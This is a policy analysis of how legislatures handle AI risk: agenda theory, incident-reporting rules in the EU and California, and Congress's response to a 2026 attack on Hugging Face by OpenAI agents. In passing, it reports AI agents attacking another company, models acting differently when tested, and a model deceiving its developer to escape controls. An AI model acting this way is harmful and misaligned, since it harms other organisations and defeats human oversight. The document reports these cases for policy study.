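Jones and Baumgartner showed by simulation that indicator lock can produce high kurtosis. They generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of them normally distributed. When they weighted the indicators equally, the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to that of a bell curve. Kurtosis rose to 5.65 when they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each.

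Government budgets change far more unevenly than a bell curve would predict. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) studied changes in national spending in the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark and Belgium, along with Danish local and American state budgets. The changes followed a power function, in which doubling the size of a change divides its frequency by a fixed factor. If that factor is four, a change of four standard deviations is a quarter as common as one of two, whereas on a bell curve it would be about 1/400 as common. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Increases were more punctuated than decreases in most systems, and local governments changed their budgets less abruptly than national ones.

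Wars are unlikely to account for all sudden budget changes. Baumgartner puts kurtosis in the US federal budget at 66 for defence and 40 for domestic spending. Baumgartner and colleagues also describe research on French spending since 1820, in which the pattern of sudden changes remained when the researchers excluded wars and foreign occupation.

Baumgartner and colleagues compared 32 series of political activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark to see whether friction increases as an issue moves from public discussion to final decisions. For the United States, they report both ordinary kurtosis and L-kurtosis, which depends less on a few extreme values.

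| US federal activity | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3 | 0.12 |
| Bills introduced, House | 12.66 | 0.21 |
| Bills introduced, Senate | 66.00 | 0.23 |
| Hearings, House | 26.89 | 0.33 |
| Hearings, Senate | 34.21 | 0.27 |
| Statutes | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| Budget authority (legal permission to spend) | 66.47 | 0.48 |

The budget figures fit the prediction well, but the earlier stages fit it less well. Statutes should meet more friction than hearings because they need more people to agree, yet they score lower than hearings on both measures. The choice of measure also matters, since the Senate's bills look almost as uneven as budgets on ordinary kurtosis but close to the House's bills on L-kurtosis. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe L-kurtosis as useful for small samples but note a debate about whether it captures what the theory is about.

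High kurtosis can also have causes other than friction. Suppose half of a government's programmes have normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half with a standard deviation of 5. Pooling them gives a kurtosis of about 5.6, almost the same as in the simulation of indicator lock, though no programme has changed in bursts. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that a common way of spotting power functions on a graph can also mislead. Two of the three had worked on the 2009 budget study.

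This research does not provide a kurtosis figure for AI. The argument from the central limit theorem requires a wide range of policy areas, and Baumgartner and colleagues say it does not apply to a single one. The research does support a modest expectation that pressure on AI will build for some time before legislators act, but it offers no way to predict when they will.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

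Overseers can look for trouble themselves or wait for others to report it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, a legislature inspects a sample of what agencies do through routine hearings, studies and site visits. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, get information and go to court, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress's lack of patrols did not prove neglect, because it had good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols use up time on agencies that are behaving well, while alarms lead legislators to problems their voters care about.

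Congress does plenty of both. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, often in response to an alarm and partly to look good to interest groups and constituents. Oversight also includes writing to an agency to demand answers. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

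Alarms work badly for some AI risks because they depend on somebody noticing a harm, knowing its cause and gaining by reporting it. A slow harm, such as people gradually losing skills as they hand tasks over to AI, has no single event that would prompt anyone to raise an alarm. Other harms can go unnoticed. Job applicants rarely learn that a screening system scored them unfairly, and a developer's own staff may not know that a model behaves differently when tested. An unprecedented harm has no earlier victims to report it, and for a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted pandemic, the first alarm might come too late to prevent anything.

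The person who raises an alarm may also have their own motives. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) reworked the idea of patrols and alarms to examine when legislators can learn from them. Legislators without technical knowledge have to decide whether to believe the person complaining, which is easier if that person shares their interests or would be penalized for lying. A company that complains about a competitor's model meets neither condition especially well.

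Defenders of relying on complaints usually argue that routine inspections cost more. Suppose an agency is responsible for 100 AI products and each takes ten staff days to inspect. Inspecting them all takes 1,000 days, while investigating complaints about eight of them takes 80. The extra 920 days are worth spending only if they uncover serious enough harms. This is a strong objection to inspecting every chatbot but a weaker one to inspecting frontier models, because few companies build them and a single undetected failure could be very damaging. Inspecting those models still takes specialists whom governments struggle to hire, so one reasonable compromise is to inspect the most capable models routinely and rely on complaints for the rest.

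### Windows and focusing events

Even a widely noticed warning may come when nobody has a workable remedy or the votes to pass one. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that an issue moves forward when three streams meet: a problem that people recognise, a policy already worked out, and favourable politics. He called the brief period when they can meet a policy window. As in the garbage can model, the solution can come before the problem, so advocates have reason to draft a bill years ahead and wait for a window.

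Kingdon's account explains change better than it explains long periods without change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains those periods through what Baumgartner and Jones called policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. If everyone treats AI as a matter of economic competition, legislators will mostly hear about it from trade officials and companies. An incident can break the monopoly by leading people to treat AI as a matter of public safety.

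Kingdon counted crises, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as things that draw attention to a problem. Birkland argues that this was too broad. In his stricter definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. A slow rise in AI-assisted fraud would not be a focusing event, even if people lost a lot of money.

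*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their policy area. They could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to expand or contain an issue. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Differences in who is active in a field help to explain why some events lead to more change than others. Companies, safety advocates and civil rights groups are ready to interpret any AI incident, so the first public explanation may shape policy as much as the damage does.

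### The formal alarms for AI

Legislators have begun to require AI companies to report incidents, so that officials do not have to rely on the news to learn of them. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These companies must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

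The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets deadlines for the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents without "undue delay". A company that signs has two days from learning of its model's involvement to send a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports, so outsiders have little basis for judging how often companies send them.

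Article 90 allows for warnings that do not depend on the company. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts, but it has no deadline. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. Article 90 does not require alerts to be public, so a lack of known examples would not prove that the panel has never sent one. Qualified alerts suit hidden risks better than incident reports do because the experts can act before anyone is hurt, but the experts need enough access to a model to suspect a problem.

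California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are confidential, and the office's first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027, so the public cannot yet judge the law by how it has been used.

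The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, with the threshold set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If agents broke into a company and caused moderate losses but no injuries, the incident might not trigger the reporting duty.

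Employees are the fourth source of formal warnings. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. In Europe, the AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees have no reporting deadline, and most use of these channels is again confidential. The best-known employee warnings of 2026 reached legislators through public statements instead.

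Late notice undermines all such arrangements. In Australia, the government learned late of a breach of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, so officials had less time to respond.

### From the July attack to December 2026

On 11–13 July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). Reporting deadlines that run from the developer's discovery would therefore have started only on 20 July. If the European code and California's rules had both covered the incident, the first report would have been due by 25 July under the European code and by 4 August in California.

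On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published fuller reports on the attack. METR, which tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. The event met most of Birkland's conditions because it was sudden and unusual, did harm and suggested worse to come. But the public learned of it in stages, hearing of the attack in July and of its scale six weeks later.

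Congress reacted most visibly in September. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about an investigation his subcommittee was planning, and asked him to answer 16 questions by 1 October (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. In the same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for colleagues, and the speakers included Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

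By 15 September Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. They wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They had introduced the bill in September 2025, ten months before the attack. As Kingdon's account would predict, the incident gave a finished proposal a new argument. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the senators used a "fire alarm", the attack, to argue for a "police patrol", the testing programme.

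House members promoted a "kill switch" bill and a broader bill on safety frameworks. None of these bills had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on another bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but wondered aloud whether it would gain support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited a tight timetable and other priorities. On the day of the Hawley–Blumenthal letter, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch.

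Lack of time was only one obstacle. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A longer session might not have changed either man's position, and most bills would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for AI safety legislation before the November election as "essentially shut". The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. Senator John Kennedy still planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which requires no vote if nobody objects. He thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it.

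The responses that did come needed few people to agree. A senator can write a letter or open an inquiry without winning a majority, and the White House could reach a voluntary accord with company leaders without Congress. In late September, Trump and six chief executives signed an accord that relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. At about the same time, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. California went further and enacted two laws on independent safety assessments and a register of AI auditors, which LaCasse describes. Both began as bills in early 2025, so the summer's incidents may have helped them pass but cannot have inspired them.

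In early December, mandatory incident reporting, federal safety standards and continuous independent testing were still only proposals in Congress, according to AP. Democrats had won control of Congress for the following year. The record fits the theory of friction, since easier actions came first and there was no federal statute. It is a weak test, though, because both a long delay and a sudden law would fit the theory, and one case without a deadline cannot contradict it.

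### Separating the causes

Other events besides the attack pushed AI up the agenda. LaCasse cites unnamed people with knowledge of the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks, who said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for their bill. Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, named the hacking incidents in their letter. Participants may give the reason that sounds most persuasive, but these accounts suggest that different proposals had different triggers.

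The rush of activity in mid-September came about eight weeks after the attack was disclosed but only days after Coxon resigned, which is some further evidence of the employees' influence. But Congress is usually away in August, and the detailed reports on the attack came out at the end of that month, so members may have been responding to those reports at their first real opportunity. Another possibility, based on the threshold model, is that Coxon's warning had such a large effect because the attack had already built up most of the pressure.

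Lobbying is hard to separate from the incident for a different reason, which is that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and OpenAI was also asking Congress for rules. If the attack led OpenAI to lobby, the lobbying is one way the attack affected Congress, and treating it as a separate cause would understate the attack's effect. But OpenAI may also have wanted one national standard for commercial reasons, in which case it might have lobbied anyway. Public support from AI executives does not always help their cause. Trump said that it was odd for an industry's leaders to ask for strong regulation, and cited this as a reason for suspicion.

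The election probably slowed Congress by taking up weeks of legislative time, but probably also encouraged it by giving candidates a reason to take a position on AI. Representative Bill Foster, who wanted a special House committee on AI, said AI was often the top issue for voters he met. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but a single poll taken after the agent attack on Hugging Face cannot show how much opinion had changed. The change of party control also affects what Congress can pass in 2027, and would do so even if the attack had not happened.

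No study has yet measured these effects separately, and a before-and-after count of bills would not distinguish them. Records of what each office was drafting in June, before the attack, would be more useful. If a senator's staff were already working on agent testing then, the attack may have changed the bill's chances more than its contents. A reporting duty that first appeared in drafts after 26 August and covered break-ins without injuries would be much better evidence that the incident itself had changed what legislators wanted.

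## How legislatures ration committee and floor time

Even after a warning has put a risk on the agenda, several people can stop a bill about it by doing nothing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in June 2026. Their bill would make AI developers report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, but co-sponsors cannot schedule a hearing or a vote.

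### The route from referral to a vote

The Speaker of the House refers each bill to one or more committees on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. Drafters can influence the referral by choosing which agency the bill relies on. The FRONTIER Act relies on the commerce secretary, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. Different committees oversee those departments, so two bills about the same runaway model could go to different legislators.

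The committee chair has the most discretion. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that a chair controls the agenda and the hearings and decides which bills reach a vote. A chair can therefore block a bill without arguing against it. When House Democrats choose their chairs, a party committee recommends names based on merit, length of service and commitment to the party's agenda, and then all the party's members vote. Chairs therefore have good reason to favour subjects their party cares about.

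Even a committee chair who is sympathetic to work on AI has other subjects to cover. Zoe Lofgren, who was in line to lead the House Science Committee from January 2027, told the news site FedScoop that her legislative priorities were quantum technology, nuclear fusion and AI. She also planned to investigate cuts to research grants, withheld science funds and the reorganisation of the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the site's article *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

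Chairs also choose what a hearing is about. In December 2026, the House Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee held a hearing with a title about how AI was improving American lives and advancing discovery (*Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). In May, a guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had listed Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, as the subcommittee's chair. So the subject of a single hearing is weak evidence of what a chair worries about.

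If the chair goes ahead with a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The bill then needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders control.

| Step | House gatekeeper | Senate gatekeeper | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Speaker, advised by the parliamentarian | Presiding officer, advised by the parliamentarian | Redraft the bill around another agency |
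| Hearing and markup | Committee chair | Committee chair | Add the text to another bill |
| Floor schedule | Speaker and Rules Committee | Majority leader | House: a petition signed by 218 members. Senate: unanimous consent |
| Ending debate | Simple majority | Usually 60 senators | A special budget procedure, for taxes and spending |
| Signature | President | President | Two-thirds of both chambers |

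It is seldom practical for members to force a floor vote without the leadership's support. In September 2026 ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to congressional leaders urging them to take up AI legislation urgently, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. They would have needed another 208 signatures to force a vote on a bill. Days earlier, Speaker Johnson had dismissed calls to regulate AI.

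The November elections replaced many of these gatekeepers. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they can schedule whatever hearings they want, but they will still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), and overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

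### Why the full chamber is the bottleneck

The political scientist Gary Cox explained in *The Organization of Democratic Legislatures* (2006) why legislators accept such unequal powers. He imagined a legislature in which any member could raise any bill and speak for as long as they liked. The single queue for time in plenary sessions, which are meetings of the whole chamber, would soon become unworkable, and members could kill a bill by talking until time ran out. Legislatures therefore limit debate and give some members special power to put bills on the plenary agenda or keep them off it. Political parties then compete for the offices that carry this power.

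Suppose a chamber has 1,200 hours of floor time a year, and budgets, expiring laws and appointments take up 900 of them. If each contested bill needs 30 hours, the chamber can deal with ten in the remaining 300. If a war or a late budget then adds 150 hours of unavoidable business, the chamber can deal with only five contested bills, even though its unavoidable business has grown by only a sixth.

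Bills that almost everyone supports need far less floor time. The House can limit debate to 40 minutes on a bill that two-thirds of those voting will support, and the Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent. The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent in February 2025 and the House by 409 votes to 2 in April. Scarce floor time therefore favours AI risks that have a simple remedy that few oppose, whether or not those risks are the most serious.

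### How much of the agenda is already fixed

In a 1977 study of how the US Senate sets its agenda, Jack Walker separated the problems senators have to deal with from those they choose. Some business, such as the budget, returns on a regular schedule. Other business returns irregularly, when a law needs renewing or amending, and crises have to be dealt with at once. Senators can take up problems of their own choosing only in the time left over. Walker thought such a problem was more likely to reach the agenda if it affected many people, there was convincing evidence that it was serious, and it had an easily understood solution.

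All of these kinds of business competed for attention in one week of April 2026. Congress was debating money for the Department of Homeland Security, the government's surveillance powers and the war with Iran, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The department needs funding every year, Congress had last renewed a major surveillance law in April 2024 for only two years, and the war was a crisis. A subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. Chatbots that harm children meet Walker's tests for spare time better than loss of control does, since parents can already describe the harm and legislators can picture a remedy.

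Scott Adler and John Wilkerson similarly argued in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012) that legislators create much of their own unavoidable business by giving laws and programmes expiry dates, which force Congress to reconsider them later. An expiry date would secure an AI safety law a place on a future agenda, whereas a permanent law might go unrevised for years while models change. But each expiry date also uses floor time that a future Congress might need for something else.

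Legislatures can run late even on work they cannot avoid. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft on 15 November, more than six weeks into the financial year it was meant to fund. Unfinished spending bills take up the last weeks of a session, when sponsors of other bills also want floor time.

### How jurisdictions divide AI

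The Future of Life Institute's guide lists 15 congressional committees with a role in AI policy, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The two chambers divide the subject differently.

| AI subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards and testing | Commerce, Science and Transportation | Science, Space and Technology |
| Chip export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
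| Civilian cybersecurity | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Energy for data centres | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce |
| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Copyright and the courts | Judiciary | Judiciary |

These are the main committees, but others can claim jurisdiction over the same risk. The Senate's homeland security committee approved a bill that would make developers evaluate models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one that would let the president restrict exports of AI systems able to help build weapons of mass destruction. A House Homeland Security subcommittee also covers such weapons. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that technology has no committee of its own, unlike agriculture or financial services.

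Overlapping committee jurisdictions help a legislature find problems but make them harder to settle. Baumgartner and Jones argued in *The Politics of Information* (2015) that competing committees bring in more kinds of evidence and notice more problems, while clear jurisdictions make it easier to control what happens next. In *Congressional Dysfunction* (2016), a study of congressional hearings, Jonathan Lewallen, Sean Theriault and Jones argued that committees were hearing more one-sided testimony and giving less attention to possible solutions. This suggests that holding more hearings on a subject does not necessarily make a law more likely. However, party polarisation grew over the same decades, so the change in hearings is hard to blame on jurisdictions alone.

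Two Senate hearings show how much the choice of committee can matter. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts a Judiciary subcommittee hearing of May 2023, where senators and witnesses discussed licensing and new regulators, with a Commerce Committee hearing of May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race". R Street, which favours light regulation, treats the contrast as a change of mood in Congress. The mood probably changed, and so did the administration, but the two committees also had different responsibilities and the chairs came from different parties, so some of the contrast would probably have appeared even if both hearings had taken place in the same week.

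Committees also compete over witnesses. In December 2026 two House committees privately interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip exports without the House Intelligence Committee. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, blamed its Republican chair and said its regular intelligence briefings made it the best placed to ask how chips had reached China. The senior Democrats of four other House committees had written jointly to Trump about Huang. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists six statements of planned or requested investigations dated between 24 November and 1 December. Four concerned Nvidia, one concerned Google's dealings with schools, and one concerned the technology that immigration and security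 agencies use.

### The proposals for an AI committee

In autumn 2026 several Democratic senators proposed bringing these subjects together. Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders on 9 September for a select committee, a special bipartisan panel, and Ben Ray Luján made a similar request on 24 September. Luján's panel would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the Senate's work on AI, and would "complement, not displace" existing committees, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. He argued that Congress was interested in AI but that the subject did not fit any one committee. MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* adds that he wanted the panel to bring in technical expertise. His letter did not set out the panel's membership or detailed jurisdiction, over which most of the disagreement would arise.

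John Hickenlooper had more leverage. The television station WFTV reported that he proposed a select committee in letters to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead Senate Democrats, while withholding his endorsement from both. Van Hollen replied on 22 November with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers to develop proposals that crossed existing committees' boundaries, while those committees kept working on bills for the near future. He also wanted the full Senate to take up bills faster when they had broad bipartisan support in committee, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

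Van Hollen's plan for faster floor votes would do more to ease the bottleneck Cox described than a new committee would. Congress already has a Joint Economic Committee, which can study a subject but not send bills to the floor. Its June 2024 hearing on AI covered topics ranging from administrative work in health care to training language models on the Energy Department's scientific data (Miller, 2024, *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth*). A joint AI committee with the same powers could produce good ideas, but it would have to persuade the existing chairs to adopt them.

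In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, bases its case for a joint select committee on the risk of AI systems that automate AI research, which it considers significant and time-sensitive. This risk suits a joint committee because it touches technical standards, national security, energy and jobs. The urgency is harder to reconcile with creating a new committee, which would lose months getting members, staff, rules and an agreed jurisdiction before it could start. That delay matters if AI research is speeding up as the think tank fears. An existing committee could hold a hearing on automated research in its first week.

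Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Some incoming Democratic chairs were also lobbying to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping a popular subject, but they also have practical reasons, since their committees have drafts under way and Commerce oversees the department that employs the government's own AI safety researchers. Ron Wyden, due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Bernie Sanders, expected to lead the committee on health, education and labour, did not commit.

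By early December neither side had won. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he had not said whether he supported a new committee. Reports about the House are inconsistent. Solender and Curi wrote on 30 November that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader and likely next Speaker, was creating a select committee on AI. A day later Lau and colleagues reported only that he had declined in October to rule one out.

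A single committee would at least make its members compare AI risks with one another, but it is less certain that they would agree on how to rank them. At the House roundtable in April 2026, members of one subcommittee left without a shared priority after raising government workers' use of chatbots, fake sexual images, AI systems refusing military orders, energy use and the possibility that people were engineering their own destruction.

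### What earlier panels achieved

Congress has already tried temporary AI bodies. In 2024, the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which encouraged Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation. The roadmap left the details to the Appropriations Committee and the "committees of jurisdiction", an arrangement that supporters of a new panel find inadequate. A House task force followed with a report in December 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* called the report's conclusions non-committal but still supported renewing the task force. By September 2026, such efforts had produced only basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

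Luján answers that task forces and working groups cannot build expertise or supervise anything for long. The House's two climate committees are a better test because each lasted four years. Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the first in 2007, over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee. It could investigate but not write laws. The House passed a major climate bill in 2009, but only after Henry Waxman had defeated Dingell for the Energy and Commerce chair and used that committee to draft it. The Senate never voted on the bill, and Republicans closed the select committee when they took control of the House in 2011.

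The second climate committee, which ran from 2019 to 2023, also lacked the power to write laws. In 2020 it published a plan of more than 500 pages, and some of the plan's ideas resembled parts of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The resemblance may reflect the committee's influence or what most Democrats already wanted. Either way, the Act depended on negotiations in the Senate and on the budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement.

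The best example for supporters of select committees is the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. In March 2024 its leaders introduced a bill to force the sale of the video app TikTok. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0 two days later, and it became law in April as part of a foreign aid package. The select committee's members had prepared the case, but they needed a willing standing committee to act on it. The select committee has since become another body with an interest in AI, holding its own hearing on the subject in June 2025 (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

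The China committee also had to be renewed. After the 2024 election, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged House leaders to re-establish it for the next Congress (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges Renewal of House CCP Committee*). A House AI committee would face the same decision every two years, and a new majority could let it lapse.

The House used a stronger model in 2002, when it had a temporary committee assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. Standing committees sent recommendations, but the temporary committee wrote the final text. Leaders of both parties sat on it and the majority leader chaired it, so the people who controlled the floor had already worked on the bill. None of the AI proposals publicly goes that far. Committee jurisdictions proved harder to change afterwards. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001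 reported that the new department answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and Congress largely ignored the commission's advice to consolidate them.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) uses that commission as a precedent for a different one, which would be bipartisan and have members from government and the private sector. The new commission would use no committee time while it worked, and chairs might find it less threatening than a rival committee. But its recommendations would compete with every other proposal for committee and floor time.

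### The defence bill as a vehicle

Supporters can avoid much of this queue by attaching their proposal to a bill that has to pass. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, has passed every year for at least half a century and gets floor time whatever it contains. Members who dislike one provision have to weigh it against the rest of the bill, which in 2026 included a pay rise for the armed forces. A president who objects to a provision has to veto the whole bill.

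Supporters of chip export controls took this route. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which then had no clear path through the Senate on its own. The House's version of the defence bill lacked comparable provisions, so supporters tried to add them while leaders of the two chambers negotiated the final text.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to include three measures in a must-pass bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a tracking or monitoring mechanism, and the Match Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, was the last person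 who needed to agree, so he could still veto the measures' inclusion. Congress had yet to pass the package, and its final text had not been published.

Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill is risky because a few people can remove it in private. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied negotiators to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. Opponents of state AI laws also failed that year to restrict them through must-pass bills. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put similar limits into the year's defence bill failed too.

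Model-safety bills had no equivalent route in December 2026, partly because legislators had not agreed on a text. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not accepted the changes. In the Senate, Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune had discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions, which government auditors could check, but negotiators were also debating how far to block state laws. Chip controls, by contrast, had committee approval, support from both parties' House leaders and an obvious link to China's military. Trump had also said he opposed selling China the most advanced chips, while he resisted new rules for AI developers.

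Defence bills have included other AI provisions, such as a requirement for human action before the United States uses nuclear weapons. Sponsors of a safety bill could therefore try to attach their bill to next year's defence bill, perhaps by presenting it as protection against cyberattacks or weapons. They would probably have to leave out anything without a plausible connection to defence.

An AI-related subject can also get floor time on its own. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would, among other things, direct regulators to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. The bill got well over the 60 votes that most bills need. Crowell & Moring found concern about data centres in both parties.

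### Counting hearings, bills and laws

The available counts show many more AI proposals than laws, but they aren't directly comparable. The R Street Institute puts the number of AI bills introduced in the first four months of 2025 at more than 1,000, most of them in the states. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year. As a rough estimate, at most one bill in ten succeeded. In Congress, "dozens" of bills to regulate or promote AI were pending in September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

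Crowell & Moring's survey lists six bills or planned bills under frontier model safety, four under cybersecurity and three under data centres, along with others on workers and national security. These numbers reflect what a law firm thought its clients should know. Among enacted federal laws, the Take It Down Act of 2025 dealt with one harmful use of AI, but there was still no general statute on frontier model safety.

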